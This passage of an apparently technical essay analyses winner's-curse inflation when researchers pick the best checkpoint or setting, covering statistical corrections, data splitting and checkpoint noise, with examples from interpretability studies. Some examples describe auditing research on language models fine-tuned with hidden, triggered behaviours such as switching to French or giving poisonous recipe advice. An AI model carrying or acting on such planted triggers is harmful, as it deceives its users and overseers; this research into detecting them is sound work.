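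Zhang and Zhao had calculated an upper bound of 1.30 points before the rerun. Part of the gap between that bound and the rerun result comes from their formula, which uses √(2 ln K) instead of κ_K. For the 40 candidates they assumed, this gives 2.72 instead of 2.16. The rerun searches also tried a median of only 16 candidates, for which κ_K is 1.77. Using that value would reduce the bound to about 0.85 points. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the gap to the shared test rows, which typically numbered 6,000. They also measured the excess over a model already chosen for doing well on validation data, whereas the bound applies to the excess over an average candidate.

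An inflation of 0.27 points can still decide a close comparison. Across 104 datasets, it raised the share on which Orcetra beat both competitors by 4.8 points, from 32.7% to 37.5%. But a winner's score can also drop on a retest for reasons other than the winner's curse. When Zhang and Zhao corrected the whole procedure, Orcetra's win rate fell by 25 points, from 59.4% to 34.3%, mostly because computing time had been unequal. Orcetra had run for a median of 120 seconds on a 60-second budget, while one competitor kept to 62.

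*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of selection on 2,047 tabular datasets, measuring performance by AUC (the area under the ROC curve). AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Using test data to decide when to stop training raised the measured AUC by an average of 0.008. This is the experiment closest to choosing a checkpoint, and the small effect makes sense if successive checkpoints from one training run make similar errors.

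Other choices had larger effects in the same study. Reporting the best of ten random seeds instead of their average added 0.045 AUC. In a second experiment, the increase was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. Choosing the best of ten model configurations on test data added 0.040. Roth compared the chosen configuration with one picked at random, so the 0.040 includes the true gain from using a better configuration as well as luck.

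Choosing the best seed inflated the score less on larger datasets. Choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.137 AUC with 50 rows of data, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. The formula also predicts a smaller effect with more data, but it predicts a drop by a factor of 6.3 between 50 and 2,000 rows, and the observed drop was a factor of 2.3. The effect then fell by a factor of eight between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, but Roth used a different group of datasets for the larger sizes.

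Roth found the same inflation, 0.013 AUC, with 1, 5 or 11 candidate algorithms, which he attributes to highly correlated errors. But selection can't explain the inflation with one algorithm, because there is nothing to choose. The two procedures he compared probably differed in some other way, so the experiment is weak evidence about how inflation grows with K.

Many studies of model internals have between 10 and 50 trials per condition, which makes them similar in size to the 16-question experiments. Their scores may also be less correlated across layers and strengths than across checkpoints, which would leave more room for inflation. Two checkpoints a few hundred training steps apart usually behave alike, while injections at layer 5 and layer 20 can succeed on different concepts. However, true accuracy varies far more across a grid of layers and strengths than over a training run, so more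 of the best setting's lead is real.

The few direct measurements within interpretability don't show large inflation. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a 5-point drop when they tested Gemma on concepts not used to choose the setting, but this could be due to chance. Selection caused no inflation for the self-report adapters covered in the next section. Nobody seems to have measured inflation for a concept-injection grid with ten or twenty trials per cell, where the formula predicts the most.

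### Correcting the winner without fresh trials

A team that has tested its tool on all twenty available models with a known secret has no fresh models left for new trials, but it can still correct the winner's score using the other candidates' scores. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, point out that such corrections generally need an unbiased estimate for every candidate. They criticize using them where a predictive model has to fill in unobserved outcomes. A checkpoint study can get unbiased estimates more easily, because the team runs each checkpoint and counts its correct answers. But if the judge scoring the replies is too generous, the corrected score will also be too high.

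Subtracting the expected excess for equally good checkpoints would punish a checkpoint that really is better. Shrinkage avoids this by moving the winner's score towards the average according to how much of the observed variation looks real:

corrected score = average + h·(winner's score − average), with h = s²/(s² + σ²)

The team estimates s² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed accuracies. Suppose ten checkpoints average 60% on 20 independent trials each, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the best checkpoint scores 80%. The observed variance is 144, and luck accounts for 120 of it, which leaves 24 for real differences between checkpoints. Then h is 24/144, or 0.17, and the best checkpoint's corrected accuracy is about 63%.

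When the checkpoints answer the same questions, the team should subtract only the variance of their separate errors, d/(2n). Hu and Tang did this for one run with 16 questions. The winners' average advantage was 5.0 points too high before the correction and within 0.6 points of its value on held-out questions afterwards.

The correction is much less reliable for a single winner than on average. A variance estimated from ten checkpoints is uncertain by almost half its value, so in the example s² could easily be zero or 90, and h could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Shrinkage also assumes that true accuracies follow a normal distribution. If three settings in a grid work and 21 perform at chance, the accuracies are far from normal, and shrinking the winner towards the overall average would wrongly discount part of a real success as luck.

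A team can instead leave the score unchanged and widen its confidence interval. The oldest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of candidates. With ten checkpoints, each gets a 99.5% interval. All ten intervals then contain their true values in at least 95% of repetitions, so the chosen checkpoint's interval is valid whichever one is chosen. The interval's radius grows from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, making it 43% wider.

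### The zoom correction

The Bonferroni correction widens the winner's confidence interval as much for a candidate that had almost no chance of winning as for a close rival. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) developed the zoom correction, a three-step procedure, to avoid most of the widening caused by such weak candidates.

1. Take a hypothetical list of true accuracies, one per candidate, and note how far each falls below the best on the list. Call this gap Δ_j.
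2. Accept the list if every observed accuracy lies within max(r, Δ_j/2) of its hypothetical true value. Choose r as the smallest radius at which the correct list would pass at least 95% of the time.
3. Collect all the lists that pass. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value they give for the winner's true accuracy.

A candidate far below the best gets a wide allowance in the second step. Its error almost never exceeds that allowance, so it accounts for very little of the 5%, and r can be smaller for the candidates near the top.

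No computer could check every list, but Zrnic and Fithian show that it is enough to solve one equation for each end of the interval. Let g_j be the observed gap between the winner and candidate j, with g_j = 0 for the winner itself, and let S(x) be the probability that a candidate's error exceeds x in either direction. The distance from the winner's score down to the lower end is the r that solves

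Σ_j S(max(r, (g_j − r)/3)) = 0.05

The upper end uses (g_j + r)/3. For a candidate with a large gap, the term is close to zero. If all the candidates are close together, every term is S(r) and the result is the Bonferroni radius. If the winner is far ahead of the others, only its own term remains and the interval is nearly the uncorrected one.

The table below applies this to a winner that scored 60%. It gives the half-width of the 95% interval in percentage points, using the normal approximation and the winner's standard error for every candidate.

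| Candidates | Trials each | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 close together | 20 | 21.5 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| 10 close together | 200 | 6.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 3 close together, 21 at 10% | 200 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 at 60%, 23 at 10% | 200 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 6.8 |

The zoom correction helps most on a layer-strength grid where many settings don't work, and least with small samples. The lower end of its interval improves on Bonferroni's only if some candidate trails the winner by more than four Bonferroni radii. For ten checkpoints with 20 trials each, that gap would have to exceed 123 percentage points, which is impossible because two accuracies can differ by at most 100. With 200 trials each, it would have to exceed 39 points.

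The method requires a reliable bound on each candidate's error, which the normal approximation may not provide with 20 trials. The candidates don't have to be independent, so checkpoints can be tested on the same questions. The version above allows for the worst possible dependence, so its interval can be wider than necessary when errors are highly correlated. If researchers know the joint distribution of the errors, they can simulate it and get a narrower interval.

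The interval also covers the highest true accuracy among all the candidates, so if its lower end is above chance, the data support the claim that at least one setting works, even after allowing for the search. In the first row of the table, the lower end is about 29%, well above the 10% expected from guessing on the ten-sentence task. But the 60% in the middle of the interval is still the inflated peak, so a paper that puts it in the abstract overstates the accuracy even if it also reports the interval.

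Another approach, conditional inference, accounts for the selection directly. Its interval contains the true accuracies that would make the observed score plausible among repetitions in which the same candidate came first. This interval is often extremely wide when several candidates are close. The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues limits the width by combining conditional inference with intervals that hold for all candidates at once. Zrnic and Fithian consider it typically the most powerful choice where it applies, but it requires roughly normal errors with a known or estimable covariance. With enough trials, a team that tested all its checkpoints on the same questions can estimate that covariance from its records.

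All of these corrections need the full list of candidates, including those the team tried and dropped. They also assume that the list didn't depend on the results. That assumption fails if a team finds a promising cell at layer 12 and then adds four more strengths around it. It also failed in Hu and Tang's program, which built each round's candidates on the previous winner. Hu and Tang conclude that the inflation accumulated in this way can be measured only on held-out questions.

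## The case for choosing on separate data

Researchers can compare as many of a model's checkpoints and settings as they like without inflating the reported score, if they choose the best combination on a selection set and report only its score on a separate measurement set.

This works because luck on the selection set doesn't carry over. If the winner's true accuracy is p_w, its score on the measurement set is

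Y_w = p_w + f_w

The error f_w comes from fresh trials, so it is independent of the errors that helped the checkpoint win, and it averages zero whichever checkpoint won. This holds however the team searched, and the team doesn't need a full list of candidates, as it would for shrinkage or the zoom correction. Someone who only wants to show that an ability exists can compare a single fresh score with chance, without working out the highest score that guessing would produce across the whole grid.

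Separate data protects the estimate only the first time the measurement set is used. If a team dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt and tests again on the same measurement set, its trials have become part of the selection set.

### Circular analysis and over-fitting in selection

Brain scans record activity at many thousands of locations. Researchers often search them for a region that responds to something and then report how strongly that region responds. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called using the same data for both steps "double dipping". They applied widely used analyses to noise that contained no real effect and still found effects. The journalist Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, reported that they found at least one case of double dipping in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading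 journals published in one year.

MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, hosts a simulation of selecting and testing on the same data. The simulated region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. An analyst selects the locations where the response to A most exceeds the response to D, which favours locations where noise raised the response to A. In the same data, the response to A then appears larger than the response to B, with a p-value below 0.01. Defining the region with independent data removes the distortion. A concept-injection study would make the same mistake if it picked the layer where detection was highest and then compared detection with a control on the same trials.

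Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the bias on 13 machine-learning datasets, using a classifier with only two settings to tune. They estimated its error rate by cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth and repeats until every example has been in a test. Tuning the settings once on all the data beforehand lets the test examples influence them. When they instead tuned afresh in each round, without the test examples, the estimated error rate rose on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points and by 0.28 on average. This increase is small, but it was often at least as large as the difference between competing classifiers.

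Cawley and Talbot also examined the popular shortcut of tuning on the first five of 100 random divisions of a dataset and using the median settings for all 100. The shortcut made one of three practically equal methods look significantly better than the others. Some bias remained even in a simulation where no test example had influenced the tuning, because the median of five tuned values is more reliable than a single tuned value. The shortcut therefore measured a better tuning procedure than the one it was supposed to assess.

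### Three ways to divide the data

The simplest procedure divides the concepts once:

1. Before scoring anything, assign the concepts at random to a training set, a selection set and a measurement set.
2. Train the model on the training set and save checkpoints.
3. Score every checkpoint and setting on the selection set and keep the best.
4. Score that winner once on the measurement set and report the result.

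A study that does not train its model needs no training set. The reported score estimates the accuracy of one checkpoint at one setting on new concepts of the same kind. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues divided their concepts this way when they tested Gemma.

Nested cross-validation suits a study with too few concepts to set any aside permanently. With 20 concepts, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the concepts into five groups of four.
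2. Set one group aside. Train the model and choose a checkpoint and setting using only the other 16 concepts, with a smaller cross-validation among those 16 to make the choice.
3. Score the result on the four concepts set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other groups and average the five scores.

Every concept contributes to the measurement, but never in a round where it influenced the choice. The average over the five rounds estimates how well the whole routine of training and choosing works when it has 16 concepts to learn from. It isn't the accuracy of any one checkpoint, because the rounds may pick different ones. The team would then run the routine on all 20 concepts to get a checkpoint to use. Each of the five rounds takes four training runs for the rotations and a final one on all 16 concepts, so the plan above takes 25 in total. No training is needed if the checkpoints already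 exist and were trained on other concepts.

Repeated random splitting is cheaper still, because it reuses stored answers:

1. Run every checkpoint on every prompt and record which answers were right.
2. Divide the prompts at random into two halves.
3. Find the checkpoint with the highest score on one half and note its score on the other half.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and average the scores noted.

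Chang and colleagues measured their 1.3 points of inflation in this way. The average across splits estimates the accuracy of a checkpoint chosen using half as many prompts as the study had. More splits make the average less dependent on how the prompts were divided, but all 200 splits use the same 100 prompts, so an unrepresentative set will bias every split.

### Why a concept has to stay on one side

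If a team with 20 concepts and 20 trials of each uses ten trials of every concept to choose a checkpoint and the other ten to measure its accuracy, the two sets of trials will be separate but will cover the same concepts.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60% over concepts in general, but each does better on different concepts, with a standard deviation of 25 points in its success rate across concepts. If each checkpoint is tested with ten trials on each of 20 concepts, the highest score will be 9.7 points too high on average. Retesting that checkpoint with ten new trials per concept on the same 20 concepts reduces the bias only to 7.6 points, because it was chosen mainly for doing unusually well on those concepts. Testing it on 20 new concepts removes the bias.

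The remaining bias would be smaller if the same concepts were easy for all the checkpoints. It would be larger if the model's answers involved no random sampling, because repeated trials would then give the same answer and the two halves of the data would be identical. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the underlying error, which is to treat several observations of one subject as independent, with the concept taking the place of the subject here.

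How the data should be split depends on the study's claim. If the claim is that a model will notice new concepts, all trials of a given concept should be on the same side of the split. If the claim is that a tool will work with new questions, all replies to a given prompt should be on the same side. Closely related concepts, such as "bread" and "loaf", should probably stay together as well.

### Two hundred splits of a prompt bank

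Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied repeated splitting to a tool for auditing language models. They started with eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had learned a hidden behaviour, such as answering in French after a rare trigger or adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and the eighth was a control without one. For each version, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the model describe its own behaviour in plain English.

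The difference between the model's average activations on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts gives a direction that roughly represents what the model learned. The adapter learns to answer general questions about the model's behaviour while keeping the activations close to that direction. Another term in the training objective stops the model from acting out the behaviour instead of describing it.

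Kutsyk and Zieliński scored each adapter by asking 100 general questions and sampling five replies to each. A question counted as a hit if a judge model found the hidden behaviour in at least one of the five replies. The new adapters averaged 66% across the eight models, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviours and applies it to new ones.

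They saved each adapter every 25 training steps up to step 200, which gave eight checkpoints per adapter. To avoid choosing and measuring on the same data, they split the 100 questions into random halves 200 times, chose the checkpoint with the highest hit rate on one half each time, and adopted the one chosen most often. For every model, the adopted checkpoint's hit rate on the halves not used for choosing was within 0.3 points of the reported rate.

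This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If a single checkpoint has a hit rate of 66% on all 100 questions, its average over 200 random halves will typically be about 0.3 points from 66%, regardless of how the researchers chose it, because the halves are samples of the same 100 questions. The comparison can reveal inflation only if the score for each split comes from the checkpoint that won in that split. Kutsyk and Zieliński chose checkpoints using one reply per question, and apparently scored five replies only for the checkpoints they reported and for one runner-up. If so, they averaged the scores of one fixed checkpoint, and a close match was almost certain.

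The rule for adopting a checkpoint also comes close to reporting the peak, because the checkpoint that wins most of the 200 splits will usually score highest on the full bank. With eight equally good checkpoints and hit rates near 50%, picking the top scorer could inflate the reported rate by as much as 7 points (the winner's curse) if the checkpoints' errors were independent. The inflation would be smaller here because the checkpoints answered the same questions.

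Even 7 points would not overturn the main comparison, because the average lead over the earlier method is 27 points. On the French-switching model, the new adapter scored hits on 90 questions and the older one on none. Kutsyk and Zieliński also applied the same training recipe to four versions of Gemma-4-12B, where it averaged 62%, compared with 65% for Qwen on the same four behaviours. This tests the recipe itself, which dividing the questions could not have done.

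For the model with the poisonous recipes, step 125 won 156 of the 200 splits, but Kutsyk and Zieliński made an exception and reported step 25, because its replies described a general tendency towards harmful advice and didn't just mention recipes. This choice hardly affects the hit rate, since step 125 scored 99%, within a point of step 25. But they also report that the new adapter gave nine times as many of these general descriptions for this model as the earlier method did. They had picked the checkpoint for that quality, so the factor of nine may be inflated. They could have avoided this by using half of the questions to choose the checkpoint that gave the largest number of general descriptions, and the other half to count them.

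Kutsyk and Zieliński also had to choose a checkpoint for some of the models with hidden behaviours. For three, they picked the checkpoint that showed the behaviour most strongly, without looking at self-reports. A model trained to answer trivia falsely, for example, gave misaligned answers 24.7% of the time with its trigger and 0.7% without it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* warns about results that aren't inherently independent of the selection, but luck in the self-reports couldn't have influenced this choice. This method does limit the findings to models that have learned their behaviour well. When they trained adapters for earlier checkpoints of a French-switching model, the hit rate was at most 8% until the model had largely acquired the behaviour, then jumped above 50%.

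### Separate concepts and separate tokens

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* divides its data much more strictly. The model is given ten labelled words, one of which may carry an injected concept vector, and must give the label of the word with the vector or answer "none". The researchers read the answer directly from the model's output scores, so each trial took little compute.

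They built four banks of 30 word lists each, for calibration, training, validation and testing, with no word appearing in more than one bank. On the calibration bank, they tried eight injection strengths at every layer of three models, or 256 to 384 combinations per model. They tested each combination on 1,000 common concepts, with one trial per concept. The best layer was 3 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

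The researchers then screened the concepts as well. They excluded the 1,000 already used and tested every other eligible English word in the model's vocabulary 30 times. They kept the best 3,000, tested each of those 300 times and kept the best 300, which they split at random into 100 concepts each for training, validation and testing.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The researchers used digits, letters and number words as labels, either in order or shuffled, which makes six versions of the task. Clean trials are the control trials, where the correct answer is "none".

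| Model | Injected, digits in order | Injected, average of six versions | Clean, digits in order | Clean, lowest of six versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 54.5 | 96.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 44.3 | 70.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 65.9 | 93.3 | 50.0 |

The winner's curse can't explain the accuracies on injected trials, because the test used new words. A concept that passed the screening because it happened to suit the calibration words would have lost that advantage in the test.

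But all 100 test concepts had passed the screening, so the results measure accuracy only on the concepts these models locate best. Accuracy for an arbitrary word could be far lower, given the gap between easy and hard concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* discloses the restriction, and screening makes sense for its main purpose of finding out how the models do the task when they succeed. The low-scoring concepts it uses for comparison are also less typical than they sound, because they come from the bottom of the 3,000 that passed the first round.

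The researchers looked for a group of attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) that controls whether the model reports an injection at all. They trained a selection method on the training concepts, chose a group of 32 heads using the validation concepts, and measured the effect on the test concepts. Replacing those heads' outputs with those from a clean run raised the share of "none" answers on injected trials from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama, and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma. The researchers selected the heads using the version of the task with digits in order, and the effect had the same direction in the other five versions.

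The clean-trial accuracies are much less certain than the injected ones. Each injected accuracy comes from 30,000 trials (100 concepts, 30 word lists and ten positions), but a clean trial has no concept or position, so each version of the task provides only 30. Qwen's 96.7% is 29 correct answers out of 30, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 99%, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Running the same prompts again wouldn't help, because the model would give the same answers. The researchers would need more word lists, which take little compute to test but some work to build, because they screened the words to make sure the model had no strong preference among them.

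### What the fresh trials cost

One objection is that small studies have too few trials to set any aside. If a team can pay for 400 trials and has ten checkpoints to compare, each trial reserved for measuring accuracy leaves one fewer for finding the best checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint on separate data removes the bias in the reported score and lowers the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy only slightly. Suppose the checkpoints' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and all trials are independent. If the team runs 40 trials on each checkpoint and reports the highest score, the chosen checkpoint will have a true accuracy of 64.2% on average, but the reported score will average 74.2%, which is 10 points too high. If the team instead runs 20 trials on each checkpoint and then 200 new trials on the one that scored highest, the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy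 will average 63.2%, which is 1 point lower, but the reported score will have no bias.

The table compares four ways to use the 400 trials. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the reported accuracy and the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy, which reflects both bias and chance. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Trials per checkpoint to choose | Fresh trials on the winner | True accuracy of the winner | Average overstatement | Typical error of the report |
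|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 62.4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 200 | 63.2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 100 | 63.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 64.2 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

If the checkpoints answer the same questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement from reporting the highest accuracy falls to about 6 points, while the loss from splitting is still about 1 point. Adding the chosen checkpoint's 20 selection trials to its 200 fresh ones for a larger sample would put 1.4 points of bias back into the result.

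The calculation assumes that fresh trials are available, but a team with only 20 secret-keeping models has none. If it used ten to choose the verbalizer's layer and ten to measure its accuracy, the estimate would be very rough. Nested cross-validation is better because it measures accuracy on all 20, and trying another layer requires no new training if the verbalizer already accepts several. The team would then report the accuracy of layers chosen by its method, and could only assume that the layer it finally picks does about as well.

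## The case for not choosing a checkpoint by its score

Fresh trials give an unbiased accuracy for the checkpoint a team picked, but that checkpoint comes from one training run. A paper about a training method usually claims that anyone who trains a model the same way will get a similar result. Testing the best checkpoint from a single run can't establish that, however many new concepts the team uses.

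Hahami and colleagues averaged accuracy over the layer-strength grid instead of choosing the best setting, but they still picked the epoch by its score. In their main results table, the 8-billion-parameter model has exactly the same scores after training on noise at random layers as it had before training, while elsewhere the paper reports 10.0% on both tasks for the same entry. This is another hint that the untrained model may have been a candidate for "best epoch". Reporting the accuracy before training and after each of the three epochs would show whether it was.

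### What each way of reporting estimates

As before, A(s, t, c) is the true accuracy of a model trained with seed s, saved at checkpoint t and tested at setting c. Let T be the last checkpoint.

| What the team reports | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| The last checkpoint, fixed in advance | A(s, T, c), the accuracy of the model this run ended with |
| The whole curve | A(s, t, c) at every saved t, including when the ability appears and whether it fades |
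| The average over the last m checkpoints | The accuracy to expect from a checkpoint drawn at random from the end of this run |
| Any of these, averaged over training seeds | What the recipe gives on average |

An average over late checkpoints makes sense when accuracy has levelled off. If it is still rising, the average understates what the run achieved.

Only new seeds show whether a whole run was lucky. Suppose a team trains S models, tests m late checkpoints of each and runs n trials per checkpoint. If all the errors are independent, the variance of the overall average is

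σ²_run/S + σ²_checkpoint/(S·m) + p(1 − p)/(S·m·n)

More checkpoints and trials shrink the last two terms, but only more runs shrink the first. The table below assumes a true average accuracy of 60%, with standard deviations of 5 points between runs and 3 points between late checkpoints of the same run. Each row uses 1,000 trials in total.

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Trials per checkpoint | Typical error, in points |
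|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 2.4 |

If every checkpoint answers the same questions, averaging removes less of the trial error than the formula implies.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

A model's score goes up and down between checkpoints even near the end of training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues measured this on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming in *Signal and Noise* (2025). On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores from the last n checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores.

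Measuring the noise across late checkpoints needs no extra training. To test whether this noise reflects other sources of randomness, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks with noisier scores across late checkpoints also tended to have noisier scores across initial weights (R² = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation) and across data orders (R² = 0.86). Checkpoint noise is therefore a useful warning sign, but measuring it can't replace training with new seeds, because the correlation doesn't show that checkpoint noise and seed noise are equally large.

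Heineman and colleagues then tested whether averaging helps developers choose a training dataset. A developer can train a small model on each candidate dataset and use the ranking to pick one for a large model. "Decision accuracy" is the share of pairs of datasets that the small and large models rank the same way. For 25 datasets, they used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with about a billion. On the average score over all 30 tasks, decision accuracy was 68.9% with final checkpoints and 71.3% when they averaged the last several checkpoints' scores at both sizes.

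The 2.4-point gain in the combined score amounts to about seven more correct pairs out of 300. Of the 16 knowledge benchmarks in the same table, ten improved, one stayed the same and five got slightly worse. These scores measured the probability a model gave the correct answer, which usually fluctuates less than accuracy.

Measuring this noise takes more than a few epochs. Heineman and colleagues used the standard deviation across 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model as a reference. On 34 of 39 benchmarks, 20 checkpoints usually gave a standard deviation within 20% of it. With only three independent checkpoints, the estimate could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to nearly twice it.

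Larger models' scores are not reliably steadier from checkpoint to checkpoint. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with between 150 million and 13 billion parameters. Over the last fifth of training, the average size of the change in score between consecutive checkpoints had no consistent relation to model size. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on multiple-choice questions over that period, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and many answers kept switching between right and wrong. With that standard deviation, the best of ten independent checkpoints would score about 4.5 points above their average.

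### Averaging scores, weights or predictions

Suppose three checkpoints each answer 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Averaging their scores gives 60% and changes none of the models. Taking a majority vote on each question raises accuracy to 64.8% if the checkpoints err independently, but leaves it at 60% if they all miss the same questions. Averaging their weights produces a fourth model, which researchers have to test to learn its accuracy.

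Nishida and colleagues tried both of the methods that create a new predictor. Their argument for averaging weights starts from the fact that late checkpoints are close together. Over a short distance, the score changes roughly in a straight line as the weights change, so

L(θ̄) ≈ (1/n)·Σ L(θᵢ)

where L is the score, θᵢ are the weights of checkpoint i and θ̄ is their average. The merged model should then score about as well as its members do on average, and its score should fluctuate less as training continues. In practice, merging also helped a little. It raised the 13-billion model's overall score from 47.7% to about 48% and cut the standard deviation from 0.6 points to 0.4 or 0.5. They expect a majority vote to match the average score too, but the example above shows that it can do better.

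Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, separate instability in the model's weights from instability in the test. They reduce the first by merging recent checkpoints into a model used only for evaluation, while training continues from the unmerged weights. To make the test more stable, they use Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They measure stability with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and near 0 if the order is random.

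For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the average τ over four mathematics and programming tests was 0.65 with ordinary scoring, 0.73 with merging alone, 0.72 with Pass@16 alone and 0.81 with both. In a separate test on 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised τ on all but MMLU, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

A higher τ is only weak evidence of a more accurate measurement. Successive merged models share most of their checkpoints, so their scores tend to form a smoother curve, and merging could hide a real dip in ability. Pass@16 also changes what is measured, because it counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. On the ten-sentence localization task, a model that made a new random guess each time would find the right sentence at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time. For this reason, Wang and colleagues keep ordinary scoring for multiple-choice tests.

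Averaging the scores is usually the right choice for a claim about a training method. Merging the weights tests a different method, training followed by merging. In a concept-injection study, merging would also require new concept vectors, because those come from the activations of the model being tested.

### Comparable measurements inside models

These studies all concern general benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much accuracy varies between checkpoints for concept injection or activation verbalizers, so the variation could be one point or ten.

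The closest work on probes is *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs. The researchers trained probes for linguistic information at successive checkpoints and plotted the average and standard deviation over pretraining seeds for each model size. They found the models' representations stay similar across seeds. This is encouraging for probes, but a model can encode much the same information in two runs and learn to report it in only one.

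Some studies use several seeds without retraining the language model, so they measure how stable a probe's result is for a given model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses three seeds, which vary the data split and the probe's initialization. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses seeds that control data splits and text sampling. The standard deviation of its probes' AUC across those seeds is below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but about 0.20 for two models when a probe trained on one dataset is applied to another.

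*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) comes nearer to reporting a whole curve. It covers seven checkpoints each of the open models OLMo-3 7B and 32B, from before training to the end of the main pretraining stage. Each condition has 360 trials, made by injecting a vector at nine sentence positions in each of 40 passages. The seeds vary the passages and vectors but not the pretraining, so the curve for each model size describes a single pretraining run. The last three 32B checkpoints are roughly 200,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to distinguish short-term fluctuation from lasting change.

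In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 small models with planted quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They then tried to recover the quirks with activation oracles (verbalizers that answer questions) and other tools. Success depended strongly on how they had trained the model, even among models that showed the quirk about equally often. They repeated the cake-baking models with three data orders, which gave them a noise floor for comparing methods. But for the activation oracles they reported the better of two layers, with an interval for that layer alone, so selection still affects those scores somewhat.

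*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares training methods at one fixed setting instead of choosing the best setting for each. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model in several ways and tested every version at layer 25 and strength 4. The detection rate was 14.4 points above the false-positive rate after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, but 13.5 points below it after training on the preferred replies alone. Picking a lucky setting for each method can't explain this 28-point gap, though a method that works best at another layer would be at a disadvantage.

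### The best score as a function of the number of attempts

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the best validation score a team should expect after n training runs. Each run uses randomly drawn hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and the draw can include the seed. Plotted against n, the expected best score starts at the average for a single run and rises toward the peak as n grows.

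If V is the score of one attempt, the best of n attempts is at most v only if all n are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Dodge and colleagues estimate P from the scores already observed, written P̂, which gives

expected best of n = Σ v·[P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ]

with the sum over the distinct observed scores. For n = 1 this is the average, and as n grows it approaches the highest score observed. Five runs that score 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% have an expected best of 60% for one attempt and 64% for two.

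Which method looks better can depend on the number of attempts. Dodge and colleagues made 50 attempts each with logistic regression and a small neural network on a sentiment test. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten attempts, but the network overtook it with more. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the best score for each method.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is too low on average for any n above 1, because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once. They instead average the maximum over every set of n different runs. In the example, this raises the expected best of two from 64% to 65%, and of five from 67.9% to 70%. They also tested bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the observed scores. With 50 observed scores, intervals meant to contain the true value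 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

The method suits training runs better than checkpoints because it assumes independent attempts, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. It also does not correct for the winner's curse, so with few trials per run the curve will rise even when all the runs are equally good.

### How many seeds?

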